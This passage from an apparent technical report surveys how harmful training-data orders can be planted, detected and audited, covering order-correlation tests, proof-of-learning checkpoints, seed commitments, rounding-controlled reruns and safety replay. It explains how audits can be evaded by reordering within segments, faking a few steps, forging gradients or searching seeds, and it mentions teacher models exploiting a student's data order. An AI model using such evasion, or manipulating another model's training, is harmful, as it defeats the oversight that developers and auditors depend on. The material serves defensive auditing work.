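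The actual correlations were typically between 0.001 and 0.1. At a correlation of 0.001, a test would need about 25 million examples to reach five standard deviations. For fine-tuned Pythia models, Kuditipudi and colleagues give their sample as 100,000 tokens in the main text but as 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens in an appendix.

The table shows some of their results. "Deduplicated" refers to a version of the training data without repeated documents. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the model had nothing to do with the order.

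| Model tested | Training order tested | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B, deduplicated | Its own | 8 × 10⁻¹³⁵ |
| A chatbot fine-tuned from Pythia 12B, deduplicated | Pythia, deduplicated | 4 × 10⁻⁵³ |
| OLMo 7B, an unrelated model | Pythia, deduplicated | 0.58 |
| Pythia 2.8B, labelled deduplicated | Pythia, deduplicated | 0.91 |
| Pythia 2.8B, labelled deduplicated | Pythia, not deduplicated | 1 × 10⁻⁶⁰ |

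Across more than 40 fine-tuned models, the p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. Three of the weakest results came from models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting ordinary text. The trace also persisted through long further training, and was still clear in a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model after another 70,000 steps.

The last two rows of the table strongly suggest that the developers published one model under the wrong label. A developer could use the same test to check a data pipeline. If a model shows no trace of the loader's intended order, it probably received a different one. An attacker could still pass this test by rearranging examples only within short stretches, which would barely change their overall ranks.

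A positive result shows that a model descends from a training run with a known order. The test can't reconstruct an unknown order or show whether someone chose it maliciously. The probes of Krasheninnikov and colleagues are similarly limited, because training them requires examples whose training stage is already known.

The guarantee also depends on random shuffling. With an easy-to-hard curriculum, even an unrelated model would assign lower probability to the later examples, so the correlation would no longer be evidence of descent. The test may be less sensitive under some learning-rate schedules, because the training re-evaluation curve can reach its minimum well before the end of training.

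Kuditipudi and colleagues also tested text from an unknown model. Counting phrases shared with different parts of the training data required several hundred thousand tokens. A more sensitive method was to retrain the last part of the original run on reshuffled data and check whether the text was unusually probable under the model trained in the original order. For models with 3 million parameters, retraining the last 2% was enough to identify text as short as 320 tokens. The evidence was less consistent for larger models. With 640 tokens from OLMo 2 models and only two reshuffled versions for comparison, the median p-values were 0.006 and 0.001, and about a quarter of trials gave values above 0.14 and 0.06, respectively.

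### Following an example's influence through training

If a finished model behaves strangely, a developer may want to know which training examples caused it and whether their position mattered. Attribution methods that follow the actual training run can estimate this. For plain gradient descent, the contribution of batch k to some measure of behaviour f is roughly

−η ∇f · (I − ηH_T) … (I − ηHₖ₊₁) gₖ

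Here gₖ is the batch's gradient, and ∇f is the rate at which the behaviour changes with the final weights. Each factor in brackets comes from a later update, where H is the curvature and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. In the one-weight example, the curvature is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, so every factor is 0.9. In a neural network, the factors depend on which batches came later, so moving an example changes its estimated influence.

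In the full calculation, multiplying by each curvature matrix takes about as much computation as one or two extra gradients, so tracing a single behaviour through a whole run would require at least as much as the run itself. A faster approximation leaves out the bracketed factors and compares gradients at a few saved checkpoints, but it ignores how later batches alter an earlier batch's effect.

Even the full formula can miss which data determined the solution that training reached. In the two-valley example with a weak pull, fifty updates on A followed by fifty on B leave the weight at +0.88. A small change to the first update would change that result by less than a millionth as much, because the weight would still settle at nearly the same point in the valley. The formula would therefore assign almost no influence to the A data, even though leaving out the entire A block would send the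 weight into the other valley. Detecting this effect requires retraining with a larger part of the data removed or moved.

### Shuffling outside the optimisation loop

LeDoux mainly recommends stopping teacher models from controlling the order of a student's data. An independent program should shuffle whatever the teacher produces, after the teacher has finished and without using the student's results. Shuffling can take as little as an hour, as it did for SmolLM3's data.

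*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that random ordering defeats any attack that depends on a carefully chosen sequence. The order still affects training, but the attacker can no longer choose it. No experiment has tested this defence against a teacher that has learned to exploit order.

Shuffling the whole dataset would undo a curriculum. A developer who wants one can instead fix the phases in advance and shuffle within each, so that an attacker can't control the order within a phase. The order of the phases then needs separate review. The method also doesn't suit reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data, since there is no complete dataset to shuffle beforehand.

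### Attacks on random number generators

The independent program needs random numbers, and an attacker could tamper with their source. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) demonstrated such an attack on randomised smoothing, a technique that adds random noise to an input many times and checks how often the classifier gives the same answer. It uses that frequency to calculate how much someone could alter the input without changing the classification.

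The researchers made this safety margin appear up to 81 times too large by changing one in every 64 bits the generator produced. The attack did not affect data order, but a corrupted generator could.

The US standards agency NIST publishes a set of tests for random number generators. Three of the tests detected every version of the attack in samples of a million bits. But NIST recommends a minimum of only 100 bits for those tests, and the two subtlest versions usually passed until the sample exceeded about 100,000 bits. The full set takes hours, so a developer can't run it continuously. Dahiya and colleagues call for standards designed for machine learning, with suitable sample sizes and tests of the random quantities that programs actually use. For data order, this would mean testing the shuffled sequence itself.

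No statistical test can show that a seed was chosen honestly. An attacker can try many seeds in a good random number generator and keep the one that gives the most useful order. The resulting sequence may pass every test, because the generator did produce it.

### Committing to an order and rerunning parts of it

An outside auditor also needs evidence that the trainer followed the agreed order. In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof of learning, in which the trainer saves checkpoints and records the data used between them. The auditor then reruns some of the training segments between checkpoints and checks that each ends close to the next saved checkpoint.

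*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adds a way to fix the order in advance. The trainer hashes each example, then hashes all of these hashes together with a 32-bit number to get the seed for both the shuffle and the starting weights. Changing a single character in the dataset changes the seed, and therefore the entire order.

The auditor can avoid rerunning everything because models briefly fit their most recent data unusually well. For each segment, the auditor measures how much better the model predicts the segment's examples than unseen text. This advantage should jump at the checkpoint just after the segment. Choi and colleagues tested the idea mainly on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Checking 1% of the examples took about 1.3% as much computation as training, not counting any reruns.

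This low-compute check can show that an example belongs to a particular segment but not where it came within that segment, which is an important gap for detecting harmful orders. An attacker could therefore rearrange 1,000 steps of data and still pass the check. Only rerunning the segment might reveal the change, and an auditor who reran two of the 18 segments at random would have an 11% chance of picking the right one.

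### Why identical reruns can give different weights

Training reruns are hard to compare because computers round the results of arithmetic. For example, a computer may get slightly different answers for (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Different graphics processors add numbers in different sequences, so the same data order and random seed can produce different weights.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) found that these hardware differences changed the model much less than a different data order did. An auditor who allows for hardware noise can therefore detect a completely different order over a long run. Swapping two neighbouring batches is harder to detect, because its effect is proportional to the square of the learning rate and could be smaller than the noise.

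Their method removes the noise. The trainer calculates with extra precision, rounds the result after each layer, and records which way it rounded whenever another processor might round the other way. The auditor copies those decisions. In tests on three types of processor, the trainer and auditor produced exactly the same model, for both an image classifier and GPT-2. If their weights differ, they can compare hashes from different points in training to find the first step on which they disagree.

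The method requires substantial extra time and storage. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the auditor had to repeat the whole run, which took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as normal. The image classifier's rounding record took up about 91 megabytes per step even after compression, or roughly 7 terabytes over 100 epochs. Nearly all of that record was unnecessary, because the auditor needed to correct only about 25 rounding decisions per step.

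*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that avoids repeating the whole run. Software on the trainer's machine records every update in a signed chain. Each record contains a hash of the batch and compact fingerprints of the weights before and after the update. The software then replays a random 1% of the updates.

If the trainer honestly records a harmful order, an auditor can detect it by comparing the batches with the agreed sequence. If the trainer falsifies the record, each false step has a 1% chance of being replayed. The chance of catching at least one of k false steps is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is 95% for 300 steps but only 5% for five. The low chance of catching a short attack matters because Shumailov and colleagues needed only three to five batches to change how some networks classified a chosen image.

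Liu and Sharma tested the system against trainers who secretly added, removed or substituted data, and the detection rates closely matched their theory. The system should detect reordering in the same way, since training on the wrong batch at a given step produces different weights.

| Method | Largest model in the tests | Cost | Main weakness for checking order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion parameters | About 1.3% of training, plus reruns | Cheap check misses reordering within a segment |
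| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million | 1.2–1.4 times the training time, plus a full rerun | Large records and a second complete run |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | Up to 1.19 times the training time and 1.11 times the memory | May miss a few false steps, and the trainer must be unable to tamper with the recording software |

*PoTS* (2025) also checks individual steps during training, so that an auditor can stop a backdoored run early. It reduces the computation needed by freezing the early layers during the check, based on evidence that backdoors particularly affect the last layers. An order that mainly changes the early layers might therefore go undetected.

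### Can a trainer forge the record?

A proof-of-learning record alone can't prove which data the trainer used. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi et al., 2021) showed that different data can produce the same record, to within any error the auditor will accept. The paper warned that a company could exploit this to falsely claim it had removed someone's data. A trainer could use the same method to hide a harmful training order.

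The forger looks for a batch of permitted examples whose gradient is close to that of the batch actually used. *zkUnlearner* (2025) defines success as

‖gradient of the real batch − gradient of the substitute‖ < ε

where ε is the forging error. This is the same kind of gradient matching that Shumailov and colleagues used to plant backdoors, but here the trainer uses it to write a false account of training.

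There are three main replies:

- **Forgeries are often less accurate than they need to be.** In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), replacing a whole batch led to errors several orders of magnitude larger than those of an honest rerun. Replacing one example was sometimes much harder to detect. In a batch of 2,000, one example contributes only 1/2,000 of the average gradient, so even a poor substitute may change it very little.
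- **An exact rerun leaves less room for error.** Once the trainer and auditor agree on every rounding decision, a substitute batch has to produce exactly the same rounded weights. A merely similar gradient isn't enough.
- **A committed order stops the forger from choosing substitutes freely.** In the scheme of Choi and colleagues, changing the dataset reshuffles everything. The forger would have to find a false dataset whose new order happened to reproduce all the saved checkpoints.

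The last reply is the most useful against harmful ordering, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that researchers have tested these methods very little. Choi and colleagues also warn that attackers might combine several tricks to evade checks that would catch each one if used alone.

### A committed seed can still be a chosen seed

Committing to a seed prevents the trainer from changing the order later, but not from choosing a convenient order at the start. In Choi and colleagues' scheme, the trainer picks the 32-bit number that goes into the seed, and so can choose among about 4.3 billion orders for the same dataset. The trainer doesn't have to train a model on each one to find a useful order.

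Suppose the trainer wants nine particular documents to fall in the last tenth of the data. A random shuffle does this about once in a billion attempts, so roughly four of the 4.3 billion seeds would work. The trainer could also add a meaningless space to one document, which would change the dataset's hash and allow another 4.3 billion attempts.

This search is much weaker than choosing the order directly, because each extra document makes success about ten times less likely. Placing nine documents late in a large pretraining run would probably have little effect. It could matter more in a small fine-tuning set, and the trainer might search for subtler features of the order.

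Public randomness would close this gap. The trainer would first publish a hash of the dataset, then set the order using a random number that nobody could have predicted at the time, such as one from a randomness beacon. An auditor could supply the number instead, as long as the auditor and trainer weren't colluding. The trainer would also have to disclose abandoned runs. Otherwise, it could keep making new commitments until it got an order it liked.

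### Adding safety examples to later training

Some safeguards, such as replay, can limit the damage even if nobody knows whether the order is harmful. Replay mixes examples of earlier material into later training. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) tested it by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on 20,000 general requests and replies, with different numbers of safety examples added. Another model scored the fine-tuned models' replies to harmful requests from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). Replay greatly reduced the harm done by ordinary fine-tuning.

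| Safety examples added | Harm score, random selection | Harm score, refusals from all harm categories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Choosing refusals that covered many kinds of harm worked better than choosing safety examples at random, but the advantage became small as more examples were added. Adding too many also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Pham and colleagues summarise their best result as a 41% reduction in harm from 0.05% more data, but in their table that reduction comes from 100 extra examples, which is 0.5% of the fine-tuning set.

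The experiment compared different safety examples but did not test where in training to place them. Spreading them evenly is still a sensible precaution, because the model never goes long without seeing one. But replaying safety examples may hide bad behaviour instead of removing it, as good data sometimes did in the experiments on emergent misalignment.

### Ending with a mixed stage

A developer can also finish training with a well-shuffled mixture of data from all the earlier stages. This should reduce the advantage of whichever data came last, if the learning rate is high enough. In the one-weight example, fifty updates on A followed by fifty on B leave the weight at −0.99. Twenty alternating updates then bring it to −0.17, but only to −0.81 with a tenth of the learning rate.

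A final mixed stage would not undo an early choice like the one in the two-valley example. Nobody seems to have tested such a stage as a defence against harmful ordering. In the nearest evidence, from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, thirty mixed epochs weakened the trace of training order but did not remove it. The stage also requires more computation, and because it repeats examples, any improvement might come partly from the repetition.

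### Repeating runs with other seeds

The most direct way to find out whether a behaviour depends on order is to train several models from the same starting weights, each on a different shuffle of the data. If one of five models flatters users and the others don't, the developer can reject that model or investigate.

Five full runs take five times as much compute as one, which is feasible for a small fine-tuning job but not for a large pretraining run. Repeating only the end of training takes much less. Kuditipudi and colleagues used OLMo 2 checkpoints whose developers had repeated the last part of pretraining with three different shuffles of the same 50 billion tokens. Each repeat used about 1% of the pretraining data, so two extra endings would add roughly 2% to the compute. Comparing the resulting models can reveal effects of the order of the final stretch, but not of any earlier choice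 they all share.

Averaging the weights of the repeated endings could also cancel some accidental effects. In the one-weight example, the opposite block orders give weights of −0.99 and +0.99, which average to zero. But if the endings reached separate valleys of the loss, the averaged model could be worse than any of them, so the developer would need to test it.

Repeated training runs offer little protection if they all use the same faulty data loader or harmful sequence of stages, because all the models could develop the same problem. At least one run should use a separately written data pipeline, and any change in the order of the stages should be tested in its own comparison.
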